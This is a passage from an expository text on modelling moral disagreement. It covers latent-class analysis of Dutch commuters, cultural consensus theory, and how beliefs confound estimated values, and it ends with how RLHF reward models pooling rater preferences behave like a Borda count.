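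That last case shows that people of the same type can give different answers. If a type's members agree with a statement half the time, they may be undecided, or they may disagree firmly with one another for reasons the model has not captured. To judge whether a country has a consensus, a reader needs the answer probabilities of its types as well as their sizes. Measurement invariance matters here too, because a mistranslated question that draws unusual answers in one country may produce a spurious type that appears only there.

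### Three types of Dutch commuter

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, applied latent classes to moral trade-offs in public policy. They used data from a roughly representative sample of 99 regular car commuters in the Netherlands, who each judged 16 national transport schemes. Every scheme would raise or lower the yearly tax on owning a car by 300 euros, the daily commute by 20 minutes, the number of serious injuries a year by 100 and the number of deaths a year by five. The commuters could support a scheme or oppose it and keep things as they were.

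The researchers used the logistic random-utility model with separate weights for each of three classes, which they named "financially-driven", "want-it-all's" and "efficient". The classes differ sharply in their support for two of the schemes. One makes the roads safer but raises the tax and lengthens the commute, and the other does the opposite. The chances of support in the table were calculated from the published weights.

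| Class | Share of sample | Supports the safer, dearer, slower scheme | Supports the cheaper, faster, more dangerous scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | 20% | 92% |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | 63% | 3% |
| Efficient | 22% | 5% | 60% |
| All three together | | 44% | 28% |
| One person with the average weights | | 38% | 13% |

A person with the average weights would resemble none of the classes. They would support the dangerous scheme 13 percent of the time, less than half the population's rate, because the want-it-alls oppose it so strongly that they dominate the average.

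The ratios between weights show the size of the moral difference. A 300-euro change in the yearly tax counts as much as about 3.4 deaths a year nationwide for the want-it-all's, and about 23 for the financially-driven.

The financially-driven class amounts to only about 14 people, so these figures are very uncertain and can't show that these commuters are indifferent to road deaths. Martinho and colleagues write that the class cares only about the tax, because that was its only statistically significant weight. But its estimated weight on deaths narrowly missed significance, and at 0.56 was larger than the efficient class's 0.36.

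Martinho and colleagues also used the classes to represent moral uncertainty, in which a decision-maker does not know which moral theory is correct. In the philosopher William MacAskill's framework, such a decision-maker gives each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and chooses the action with the highest credence-weighted value. The researchers treated each class's weights as a moral theory and its share of the population as the credence. This requires a further moral assumption, because 65 percent of commuters holding a view does not normally mean that the view has a 65 percent chance of being right, although it may be a reason to give them that much influence.

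They then imagined two AI systems choosing policies for a society, one using a single set of weights and the other using the three classes. The systems disagreed on 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies (1.7 percent), which the researchers take as a sign that moral uncertainty is worth capturing. However, the three-class system adds up the classes' values in proportion to their size. With additive weights, this gives the same ranking as averaging the weights first, so the division into classes does not affect the final decision. The 85 disagreements reflect a difference between two ways of calculating a mean. They do not measure what would change if the smaller classes had some protection, such as a guaranteed share of the decisions.

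### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type always lets a model fit its data at least as well, so researchers need a reason to stop. Martinho and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k·ln(N) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, N is the number of choices and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the answers people gave. A lower BIC is better. An extra class adds six quantities (four weights, a constant for keeping things as they are, and the size of the class), which with 1,584 choices raises the BIC's penalty for complexity by about 44 points. The class is worth adding if it improves the fit by more than that.

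| Classes | Quantities estimated | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,479.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 1,400.3 |
| 3 | 17 | 1,369.5 |
| 4 | 23 | 1,361.0 |

A fourth class improved the fit by about 53 points, so the four-class model was better by the criterion. The researchers did not fit a model with five. They kept three classes because they thought four or more would be too many to interpret, and because the gain in fit was shrinking. This is a reasonable way to produce a readable summary, but it means the number in "three moral types of commuter" is partly the researchers' decision and is not in itself a discovery about Dutch society.

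Researchers can also choose the number of types by fitting models with different numbers to some respondents and comparing how well they predict the other respondents' answers. Too few types will miss real differences, while too many will fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers can also repeat the analysis in a second sample. Types that reappear with similar weights and sizes are less likely to be due to chance.

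### A test on invented people

Nobody knows the true types of real respondents, so researchers sometimes test a model on an artificial population whose types they have set themselves. Nowak (2026) did this in *AllotNet* for a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. The model has eight types, each with its own list of weights, including seven for moral criteria. It estimates each participant's chance of belonging to each type from information such as their country, language, assigned role, answering speed and how often they skip a question.

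Nowak created eight types of artificial people and generated about 104 million responses from them. The model did not see which type anyone belonged to. Afterwards he compared the recovered types with the planted ones, using the adjusted Rand index. This index looks at pairs of people and asks whether both classifications put the two in the same group:

(pairs together in both − number expected by chance)/(maximum possible − number expected by chance)

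It is 1 when the classifications match perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

For example, if ten people belong to two types of five, a model might swap one person from each. Of the 45 possible pairs of people, 20 belong to the same type, the model puts 20 in the same type, and 12 pairs are in both groups. The number expected by chance is 20 × 20/45, or 8.9, and the maximum is 20, so the index is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28. This is much lower than the share of people placed correctly, which is eight out of ten.

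AllotNet scored an index of 0.671 across about 4.5 million sessions, well above the pass mark of 0.25 that Nowak had set in advance. With eight equally large types and evenly spread errors, a model could reach 0.25 by placing only about 56 percent of people correctly. Most of AllotNet's confusion was within two pairs of types. Its purity was 0.835, which means that 83.5 percent of participants belonged to the most common planted type in their recovered class.

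The test was still easy in several respects. The artificial people chose by adding up weighted criteria with random error, as the model assumes people do. The model also had exactly as many types as the population. The planted types differed in how often they skipped questions and how carefully they answered, among other habits. The model uses this kind of information to assign people to types, so it may have separated some types by these habits. Real people who disagree about who deserves aid might not differ in how often they skip questions.

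The model also ranked the seven criteria for the whole population in the order built into the artificial data, even though it misplaced about one person in six. A correct average is therefore poor evidence that a model has sorted individuals correctly. Nowak did not train the model on real data, since the survey had produced only 46 trial sessions. He plans to compare it with a hierarchical Bayesian model once the real study has results. That study will be far smaller than the artificial one.

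### When a type is only a convenience

The artificial population consisted of eight types. A latent-class model fitted to real people will sort them into types even if there are none, because it can approximate a smooth range of opinion by dividing it into segments, as tax bands divide incomes.

The earlier example of two statements shows how hard it can be to tell whether a population contains distinct types. Half the people belonged to a type that usually agrees and half to a type that usually disagrees, which gave 41 percent agreeing with both statements, 18 percent with only one and 41 percent with neither. A population without types, whose positions follow a single normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.33, produces the same percentages if both statements have a threshold of 0 and a noise level of 1. Adding a third statement of the same kind doesn't help,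 because the two models still predict identical answers.

The two models first make different predictions when a fourth statement is added. The two-type model predicts that about 5 percent of people will agree with exactly two of the four statements, while the smooth model predicts about 10 percent because it includes people with positions in the middle. A researcher with thousands of respondents could detect this difference. With 99 respondents, it would be about five people versus ten, which is too small a difference to tell the models apart.

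Types are more believable when few people fall between them, when they reappear in new samples, and when they predict something the researcher did not use to find them, such as how people vote. Even then, a type is a pattern in answers. Its members may never have met, may have different reasons for answering alike, and may not think of themselves as a group.

A type can be useful without being real in this stronger sense. Dividing the Dutch commuters into three classes shows that a sizeable minority would accept more deaths for a shorter or cheaper journey, which a single average would hide. That is informative even if their views form a continuum. It becomes a problem when someone treats the boundaries as facts, for example by giving each type one vote. If the researchers had kept the fourth class, the same 99 people would have had four votes instead of three, and the outcome could have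 changed without any of them changing their mind.

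## Disagreement within a group explained by differences in belief

Members of a group who answer moral questions differently may still hold the same values. Some may know their community's standards better than others, and some may have different beliefs about the facts, such as how much harm an act causes. A latent-class model explains disagreement by assigning different moral weights to hidden types within the group, so the differences in its estimated weights may partly reflect differences in knowledge or belief.

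### A shared answer key that members know unequally

An anthropologist who wants to learn which acts a village condemns has no list of correct answers, and some villagers know the local rules better than others. In 1986 the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder proposed a method for this called cultural consensus theory. It uses how often villagers agree with one another to jointly estimate the village's answers and each villager's knowledge of them.

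The theory assumes that the group has a single answer key. Each member has a competence, D, which is the chance that they know the key's answer to any question. A member who doesn't know the answer guesses, with each of the L possible answers equally likely. A member with competence D therefore gives the key's answer with probability D + (1 − D)/L. With two possible answers, that is 0.9 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.75 for a competence of 0.5. Members answer independently, so two members agree only when both know the answer or a guess happens to match.

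Two members, i and j, both know an answer with probability D_i·D_j, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and the guess matches the other's answer with probability 1/L. Their chance of agreeing is

M_ij = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/L

If two members have competences of 0.8 and 0.5 and a question has two possible answers, they agree with probability 0.4 + 0.6/2, or 70 percent of the time.

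Researchers observe how often members agree and use this to estimate each member's competence. With two possible answers and 70 percent agreement, D_i·D_j is 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. One pair gives only this product, which could equally come from two members who each have a competence of about 0.63. Adding a third member lets researchers calculate each competence separately. If the third agrees with the first 74 percent of the time and with the second 65 percent of the time, the other two products are 0.48 and 0.30. The square of the first member's competence is then 0.40 × 0.48/0.30 = 0.64, so the first member's competence is 0.8, the second's is 0.5 and the third's is 0.6. Real agreement rates contain sampling error, so researchers use many members and many questions and look for the competences that fit best.

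Once researchers have the competences, they can infer the key, giving more weight to the answers of more competent members. A member with a competence of 0.8 is nine times as likely to give the key's answer as the wrong one (probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1), and a member with a competence of 0.5 is three times as likely. If one member with a competence of 0.8 says that an act is forbidden and two with a competence of 0.5 say it is allowed, the evidence is balanced, because 3 × 3 = 9.

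To test whether the group has a single answer key, researchers correct each pair's agreement for guessing and put the results in a table. If there is one key, each entry should be close to the product of the two people's competences, so one number per person should reproduce the table. Factor analysis measures how much of the pattern one set of these numbers explains and how much a second set would add. By a common rule of thumb, the group shares a culture if the first set explains at least three times as much as the second would add and hardly anyone has a negative competence.

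This rule can miss a division within the group. Suppose two equally large camps have answer keys that agree on 80 percent of the questions, and everyone knows their own camp's key equally well. The first amount is then four times the second (0.8/0.2), so the group passes the test. Yet the camps have opposite answers to the other fifth of the questions, which may be the ones people in the village argue about. In 2012 Royce Anders and Batchelder published a version of the theory that allows several answer keys and sorts members among them, as a latent-class model does.

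### Dissenters who look ignorant

A single answer key is a reasonable assumption when the questions are about the community, such as whether people in the village condemn a man who refuses to help his brother, because a villager can be wrong about that. The assumption is much harder to defend when the questions ask what respondents themselves think is right, because the theory then has to treat disagreement as a lack of knowledge.

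A villager might know the local rules as well as anyone, with a competence of 0.8, but reject them on 40 percent of the questions and answer accordingly. She would match the key 90 percent of the time on the questions where she accepts the rules and 10 percent of the time on the others, or 58 percent overall. Her estimated competence would be 2 × 0.58 − 1, or 0.16. A thoughtful critic of the village's morals would therefore get the kind of low score expected of a newcomer who doesn't yet know the rules.

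The theory could mistake preferences for guesses in the kidney survey that Boerstler and colleagues ran, where 63 percent of respondents chose Patient A over Patient B. Respondents mostly repeated their answers when they saw the pair again, which people who were guessing would not do, so many of those who chose B probably preferred B. But the theory could explain the 63 percent by supposing that A was the key's answer, that 26 percent of respondents knew it, and that the rest guessed, half of them choosing A.

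A strong consensus does not show that the key is correct, because the key is only the set of answers that best explains why members agree, and people who have all learned the same mistake can agree just as strongly. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, recalls Michel Foucault's account of an eighteenth-century execution at which a crowd watched a man being tortured to death. A researcher who had asked spectators like these whether such punishments were just might well have found one culture and many highly competent members, but this would have shown only what the crowd believed.

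### Different beliefs about who can be harmed

Members of a group can also share a moral concern but disagree about where it applies. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue that American liberals and conservatives both judge acts by the harm they do but differ in their "assumptions of vulnerability", their ideas about who is especially vulnerable to harm. Their argument builds on the theory of dyadic morality, according to which an act seems immoral when one party intentionally harms another.

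The researchers ran twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total, according to the University at Buffalo (2026), where one of them works. A pilot and two supplementary studies linked vulnerability to moral judgment in general. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes the other nine:

| Participants | What they did | Result |
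|---|---|---|
| 400 | Judged six controversial acts, such as burning an American flag, and rated how vulnerable the target was | Vulnerability ratings predicted the judgments better than political orientation did |
| 932 | Rated targets of four kinds: the environment, marginalised groups, the powerful and the divine | Liberals gave higher ratings to the first two kinds, conservatives to the last two |
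| 1,832 religious Americans | Gave the same ratings | Same pattern, with higher ratings for the divine |
| 920 | Gave the ratings twice, a week apart | Ratings were highly stable |
| 484 | Gave their positions on eight political issues | Vulnerability ratings improved on predictions from moral foundations |
| 403 | Rated abstract definitions of the four kinds | Same political divide |
| 278 | Did a rapid word-association task | Scores correlated highly with stated ratings |
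| 186 | Chose between pairs of real charities | People favoured charities for those they considered vulnerable |
| 506 | Wrote about the vulnerability of one character in a story, or only read it | Moral judgments of the story changed |

Liberals and conservatives differed more in how far apart they rated the targets than in how they ranked them. People at both political extremes rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. People on the far left saw a very large gap and rated chief executives as almost invulnerable, while people on the far right saw vulnerability as more evenly spread. A model that recorded only which group each respondent considered more vulnerable would have shown almost no disagreement.

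Most of these results are correlations. Someone who considers the police vulnerable may condemn attacks on them for that reason, or may already side with the police and describe them as vulnerable because of it. The last study in the table is the best evidence that beliefs about vulnerability affect judgment. Its participants read about a rich executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Those who had written about how the executive might be harmed judged the refusal less harshly than those who had written about the homeless person. The writing task caused this difference, but it may also have made participants care more about the person they wrote about, so the experiment doesn't establish that only their beliefs changed.

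It is also unclear whether the findings hold in other countries or in more diverse samples, because the participants were Americans and mostly white. The researchers want to test this.

### Agreement about concrete wrongs

Womick and colleagues present their account as a rival to moral foundations theory, which underlies the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. That theory traces political disagreement to the different weights people give to five concerns, or foundations. If it is right, liberals and conservatives should disagree about which wrongs are worse even when they are given the same facts.

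*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2023) tested this by having people compare short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one pair, one man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. The 74 acts described each violated one of the five foundations. Each of 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States saw six random pairs and said which act was more wrong, or that the two were about the same.

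They analysed the answers with a hierarchical version of the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues had used for kidney patients. The model gives each act a severity for each political group and estimates how strongly the severities correlate between groups. The correlation between left and right was 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. Even between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative, it was 0.82. The equivalent figure for Britain was 0.63, but it is very uncertain because so few British respondents put themselves at either extreme.

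In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, such as abstract principles about harm or authority. The correlation was only 0.37 between left and right, and 0.05 between the two extremes. If the severities follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.91 means the two sides would order about 86 percent of random pairs the same way, and a correlation of 0.37 lowers that to about 62 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

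Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Competing moral minds?*, reached a similar conclusion by other methods. In six tests with American adults, they found smaller moral differences between left and right than the questionnaire shows. Some differences remained, however, and Blumenau and Lauderdale also found that the right gave somewhat less weight to care and more to loyalty and authority.

The concrete descriptions specify who did what to whom, so readers have less to fill in for themselves. That may be why they agree more, which would support the idea that people often share values and disagree about facts. But the choice of topics could also explain the agreement. The psychologists who wrote the descriptions deliberately avoided overt politics and references to particular social groups, so they left out immigrants, police officers and the other targets whose vulnerability liberals and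 conservatives judged differently in Womick and colleagues' studies. Readers who largely agree about the cases that were included, such as a dog in the rain, could still disagree deeply about those that were left out, such as a migrant in detention.

Blumenau and Lauderdale found that respondents, on average, judged violations of sanctity (another name for purity) about as severely as violations of care and fairness, and often picked degrading but harmless acts as the worse of a pair. This appears to conflict with the claim that all moral judgment is about harm. A defender of dyadic morality could reply that people see harm in these acts even where the researchers see none. That may be right, but supporting it requires evidence of what respondents believed about the harm, which their choices don't provide.

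The correlations also compare group averages, and the study collected six answers from each person, so it provides little evidence about disagreement among liberals or among conservatives.

### Why choices cannot separate values from beliefs

Suppose a town is deciding whether to spray its parks with a pesticide that would save money but might make people ill. Let the savings have a value of 1.5 for everyone. Each resident gives the illness a weight, w, and thinks it has a probability, b, of happening. The value of spraying is then

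U = 1.5 − w·b

Dana gives the illness a weight of 10 and thinks it is 20 percent likely. Luis gives it a weight of 4 and thinks it is 50 percent likely. For both, w·b is 2, so U is −0.5, and under the logistic formula each supports spraying with a probability of 0.38. Dana cares two and a half times as much about people falling ill, but we could not learn this from any number of votes on this proposal. Changing the amount of money saved would not reveal the difference either, because both would respond in the same way.

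This problem is worse than the missing unit of value, which does not affect the ratios between a person's weights. Here the ratio is unknown, because the same choices fit both Dana's weight on illness, which is 6.7 times the value she puts on the savings, and Luis's, which is 2.7 times. A survey can try to fix the belief by stating the probability in the question, as the Dutch transport survey stated the number of deaths. But respondents may not accept the stated figure, and real decisions seldom come with one.

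The mistake can also make a difference in values appear where there is none. In a second hypothetical town, everybody gives the illness a weight of 6, but half the residents think it is 20 percent likely and half think it is 50 percent likely. The first half will support spraying 57 percent of the time and the second half 18 percent. A latent-class model fitted to enough of their choices would divide the residents into two moral types, one of which seemed to care two and a half times as much about illness as the other.

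Differences in belief also affect averages. Dana and Luis have a mean weight of 7 and a mean belief of 35 percent, which multiply to 2.45. But the average product inferred from their choices is 2, because the person who cares more thinks the illness less likely. If scientists established that the true risk was 35 percent, and the council wanted to follow its residents' values without their factual errors, it would have to count the harm as 2.45, a figure it could not work out from their votes.

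### Asking about beliefs and changing them

The simplest remedy is to ask people separately how likely they think the harm is. If Dana says 20 percent, a researcher can divide 2 by 0.2 to recover her weight of 10. The estimate is only as accurate as her report of her own belief, and when the probability is low, a small error in that report can change the estimate a lot. If she says 10 percent instead, an error of only ten percentage points, her estimated weight doubles to 20.

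In an information experiment, researchers change what some people believe by giving a randomly chosen part of the sample credible evidence about the facts. They then compare these people's choices with everyone else's. The table shows what would happen if the evidence fully convinced both Dana and Luis that the risk was 30 percent.

| | Dana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on illness | 10 | 4 |
| Belief before | 20% | 50% |
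| Value of spraying before | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of support before | 38% | 38% |
| Belief after | 30% | 30% |
| Value of spraying after | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance of support after | 18% | 57% |

Dana and Luis disagree about spraying now that they share the same beliefs. They agreed earlier because their differences in belief and in weight cancelled out. Each person's weight is the size of the change in the value of spraying divided by the size of the change in belief. For Dana, the value fell by 1.0 when her belief rose by 0.1, which gives a weight of 10. For Luis, it rose by 0.8 when his belief fell by 0.2, which gives a weight of 4. Their other concerns about spraying don't affect this calculation as long as those concerns stay the same.

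The average does not show this effect, because average support in the table is 38 percent both before and after people receive the information. To see the effect, researchers have to know what people believed beforehand. They should also ask about beliefs again afterwards, because a person whose choice does not change may have given the harm little weight or may have distrusted the evidence.

In a study published in 2018, the economists Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso gave people pessimistic information about social mobility. This increased support for redistribution among people on the left but not among people on the right. Those on the right may put less moral weight on unequal chances in life. But they may also believe that government programmes would not make chances more equal, in which case the two groups still differ in belief after receiving the same information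 about mobility.

### When values shape beliefs

Separating values from beliefs would be easier if each had its own causes. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether thinking about values changes what people believe about the facts. In January 2020 they ran an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans. It covered migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage.

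For each topic, the researchers wrote one statement about values and one about facts. On animal welfare, the value statement was that it is wrong to eat animals, and the factual statement was that animals feel less pain than humans. One group of 375 people only rated how likely the factual statements were to be true. Another group of 385 rated them after first saying how far they agreed with the value statements. Nobody received any new information, so a person who updated beliefs only on evidence should have given the same factual answers in both groups.

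Across all participants, the two groups' beliefs were almost identical. But when the researchers divided participants by politics, they found that thinking about values had moved each side's beliefs toward those typical of that side. These opposite shifts cancelled out in the overall figures, much as Dana's and Luis's did.

In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, a draft of the same paper, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) report that the beliefs of people on the left and right differed by 0.27 on a five-point scale when they had not answered the value questions and by 0.47 when they had. The increase of 0.20 is small compared with the length of the scale but about three quarters as large as the original gap. The standard error is 0.07, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.34. The researchers found similar results when they compared Democrats with Republicans and Clinton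 voters with Trump voters.

What participants stood to gain did not affect their stated beliefs. Each participant could later divide three dollars between themselves and a charity, and someone who wanted to keep the money might find it convenient to believe that animals hardly suffer. One group knew about the donation when stating their beliefs, but their answers did not shift. Answers also did not shift when participants knew that another person would see them before deciding how much to give.

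Barron and colleagues conclude that deep values influence beliefs more strongly than money does, but three dollars is a weak test of money's influence. The experiment also leaves some doubt about what influenced the beliefs. The researchers compared participants by political leaning rather than by individual values, which they had not measured in the first group. The value questions may have reminded participants which political side they were on, leading them to answer as loyal members would. Participants may also have adjusted their answers to look consistent without changing their minds.

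Estimates of people's values will be wrong if the beliefs they report differ from the ones they hold. Suppose Dana thinks the illness is 20 percent likely, but after several questions about public health she reports 25 percent. The researcher will estimate her weight as 2/0.25, or 8, instead of 10. If the people who care most also exaggerate the risk most, this method will make a group's values look more alike than they are. Researchers can detect the problem by randomizing whether they ask about values or beliefs first, as Barron and colleagues in effect did for beliefs in their comparison.

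If Dana's belief has really changed, dividing by 25 percent gives the right weight, but her values have partly shaped that belief. Calling the disagreement factual would be accurate but misleading, because she might resist evidence that the risk is lower than she thinks. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and participants reported that their views had become more extreme.

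### How much disagreement rests on factual ignorance

Philosophers have argued about how much moral disagreement would remain if people agreed on the non-moral facts. The question matters to moral realists, who hold that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes and that people can discover them. They have to explain why whole societies have denied moral claims that now seem obvious, and many point to ignorance of non-moral facts.

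Philosophers differ in how much moral disagreement they expect differences in non-moral belief to explain. Among the realists whom Smyth quotes, Richard Boyd thought that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues, while David Brink claimed only that many moral disagreements depend on factual ones. On Ralph Wedgwood's reading, Aristotle thought some slavery was morally justified because he believed that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that they were better off as slaves. That belief is false, as educated people today can easily find out.

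Smyth objects that many apparently factual beliefs already contain a moral judgment. People on both sides of the abortion debate agree that killing a person is seriously wrong, but they cannot settle the debate by looking up what a person is, since calling a fetus a person is largely a way of saying that it matters morally. He says the same of older claims that some group is less than human. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable doubted whether Jews were human. But he did so in a text that he addressed to Jews, urging them to believe, so he can hardly have thought that they lacked human understanding. He condemned them for denying that Jesus was the son of God. They did deny this, so correcting his factual beliefs would not have changed his judgment of them.

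"Vulnerable" may be a word of this kind. Whether immigrants are more likely than police officers to suffer violence is a factual question that statistics could help answer. It is harder to say what fact someone has in mind when they rate an American flag as highly vulnerable. A flag burns easily, but so does a newspaper, so the rating may mean that the flag deserves protection. If so, Womick and colleagues were partly measuring a moral judgment, and it is not surprising that their measure predicted other moral judgments. Researchers could check this by asking about specific harms, such as how many people in each group are assaulted in a year.

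Smyth's other main objection is that people often give factual reasons that did not produce their beliefs. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say that they spread disease. If cockroaches turned out not to spread disease, that person would probably still want to exterminate them, because the belief came from disgust. Smyth relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

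To illustrate the consequences, he supposes that 75 percent of moral beliefs come from intuition and 25 percent from factual beliefs. When two people disagree, the chance that both beliefs come from intuition is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent, and the chance that both come from factual beliefs is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6 percent. He argues that factual ignorance definitely explains the disagreement only in that 6 percent of cases.

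The calculation is less damaging than it looks. The figure of 75 percent is an assumption, though Smyth considers it conservative. Multiplying the percentages also assumes that the sources of the two people's beliefs are unrelated, but on some topics, such as the risks of a pesticide, both people probably rely on facts. In the remaining 38 percent of cases, one person relies on facts and the other on intuition, and Smyth accepts that correcting the first person's facts could end some of these disagreements.

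Smyth's example of the death penalty shows how evidence could help determine whether a difference in belief explains a disagreement. The philosopher Katia Vavova suggested that people might disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters crime. Smyth asks readers whether they would change their view if the other side turned out to be right about deterrence. He expects that most would not, and cites research linking support for the death penalty to retributive emotions.

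Two supporters of the death penalty can give the same reason for their position and still respond differently if they stop believing it. Suppose that for both of them deterrence adds 2 to the value of the death penalty and their objections subtract 2.5. Retribution adds 3 for the first supporter and 1 for the second. Both totals are positive, and both people may say that they support executions because they deter murder. If they became convinced that executions have no such effect, the first would still have a total of 0.5 and would continue to support them. The second would have a total of −1.5 and would probably change sides.

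Smyth is mainly concerned with core moral beliefs, such as the equality of races and sexes, on which whole societies have differed, and he does not claim that factual explanations always fail. Within one society, many disputes are about taxes, medicines or road safety, where people are less emotionally committed to one answer and the consequences are harder to predict. His argument gives less reason to doubt that factual beliefs matter in these disputes. How much they matter probably varies by issue, so researchers would have to measure it for each one.

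## Reward models trained on the pooled preferences of many raters

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines everyone's ratings into one score per answer and uses the scores to train the language model. When raters disagree, this method does not separate differences in values from differences in belief.

### One score for each response

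A rater sees a prompt with two possible responses and picks the better one. A reward model scores each response, and the logistic function turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for writing too differently from how it did before.

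The reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no information about the rater. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared standard. If raters compare two responses and 63 percent prefer the first, its score will be about 0.53 higher, whatever kind of disagreement caused the split.

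Raters often disagree in this kind of data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of more than 10,000 pairs of responses each, with three to five raters per pair. Among pairs on which at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of cases in one collection and 24 percent in the other. When the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs, they found that length contributed to the disagreement in 38 and 44 percent of them, and errors in the responses in only 14 and 24 percent. Most of these disputes were about taste rather than morals, but a reward model treats both the same way.

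### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others.

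Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the reasoning. Suppose raters compare each response to a prompt with alternatives drawn at random from the same set. If the current scores predict that response y wins less often than it really does, raising its score improves the fit. If they predict that it wins too often, lowering its score does. The best-fitting scores must therefore satisfy, for every response y,

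average over z of 1/(1 + e^(-(r_y − r_z))) = average over z of the share of raters who prefer y to z

where z is the alternative and r_y and r_z are the two scores. The right side is y's Borda count. The left side depends on y only through its score, and it rises when that score rises. So a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation itself goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that a single set of scores really had produced the comparisons.

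If raters always choose the response they prefer, the Borda count depends on where a response stands in each person's ranking, not on how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 unit for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 percent. The mention adds 1.2 units on average, but most users prefer the answer without it, so that answer gets the higher score. The researchers add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous in other cases.

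They also found that the fitted scores and the average do agree when the differences between raters behave like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. That condition is unlikely to hold in moral disputes, where some answers divide people sharply and others hardly at all.

Real reward models also depart from the idealised proof because they produce all their scores from one set of parameters, so a change that improves one score may worsen another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind, which adds up weighted features, can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

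### Three types of rater and one length of summary

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between the Borda count and the average with three equally common types of rater. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers a medium length. The last row of the table gives the Borda counts implied by the logistic formula when raters compare the three lengths equally often.

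| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium summaries rank last by the average and first by the Borda count, although no type strongly wants them. Types A and C each prefer medium to short summaries 73 percent of the time and type B does so 5 percent of the time, for 50.3 percent overall.

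With a margin this small, the fitted score for medium length would be only about 0.01 higher than the others. The result also depends on how consistently people answer. If all three types answered with half the randomness, medium would beat short 59 percent of the time. With twice the randomness, medium would beat short only 48 percent of the time, and the Borda count would put medium last, as the average does.

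Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They treated Republicans (45 percent), Democrats (48 percent) and people who leaned to neither party (7 percent) as three types, and estimated each type's reward for each answer. With alternatives drawn evenly, the Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" highest, which was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who leaned to neither party.

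The Borda winner changed when the researchers moved a fifth of the sampling from some alternatives to others. They ran the same test on 1,519 Pew questions and found that the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top answer in 136. These results rest on estimated rewards, because no respondent had compared answers in pairs. The estimates also treat all Republicans as one type, so differences among them count as randomness. The example question was about people's own plans, so nobody needed to pick one answer for everyone.

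The average effects in the Moral Machine similarly depended on the mix of dilemmas. For a chatbot, the mix depends on which responses a language model happened to write. If it wrote many paraphrases of one answer, they would count as separate alternatives and could change the scores of the other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to near-copies, but someone has to decide when two answers are nearly the same.

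### The argument for average reward

Sometimes a developer has to choose one way for a chatbot to respond to everyone, for instance because each user's type is unknown. Shirali and colleagues argue that the developer should then aim for the highest average reward. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding 4 to all of type A's rewards would not change any prediction about type A's choices. The researchers require that a rule for combining the types rank the responses the same way after a constant is added to all of one type's rewards.

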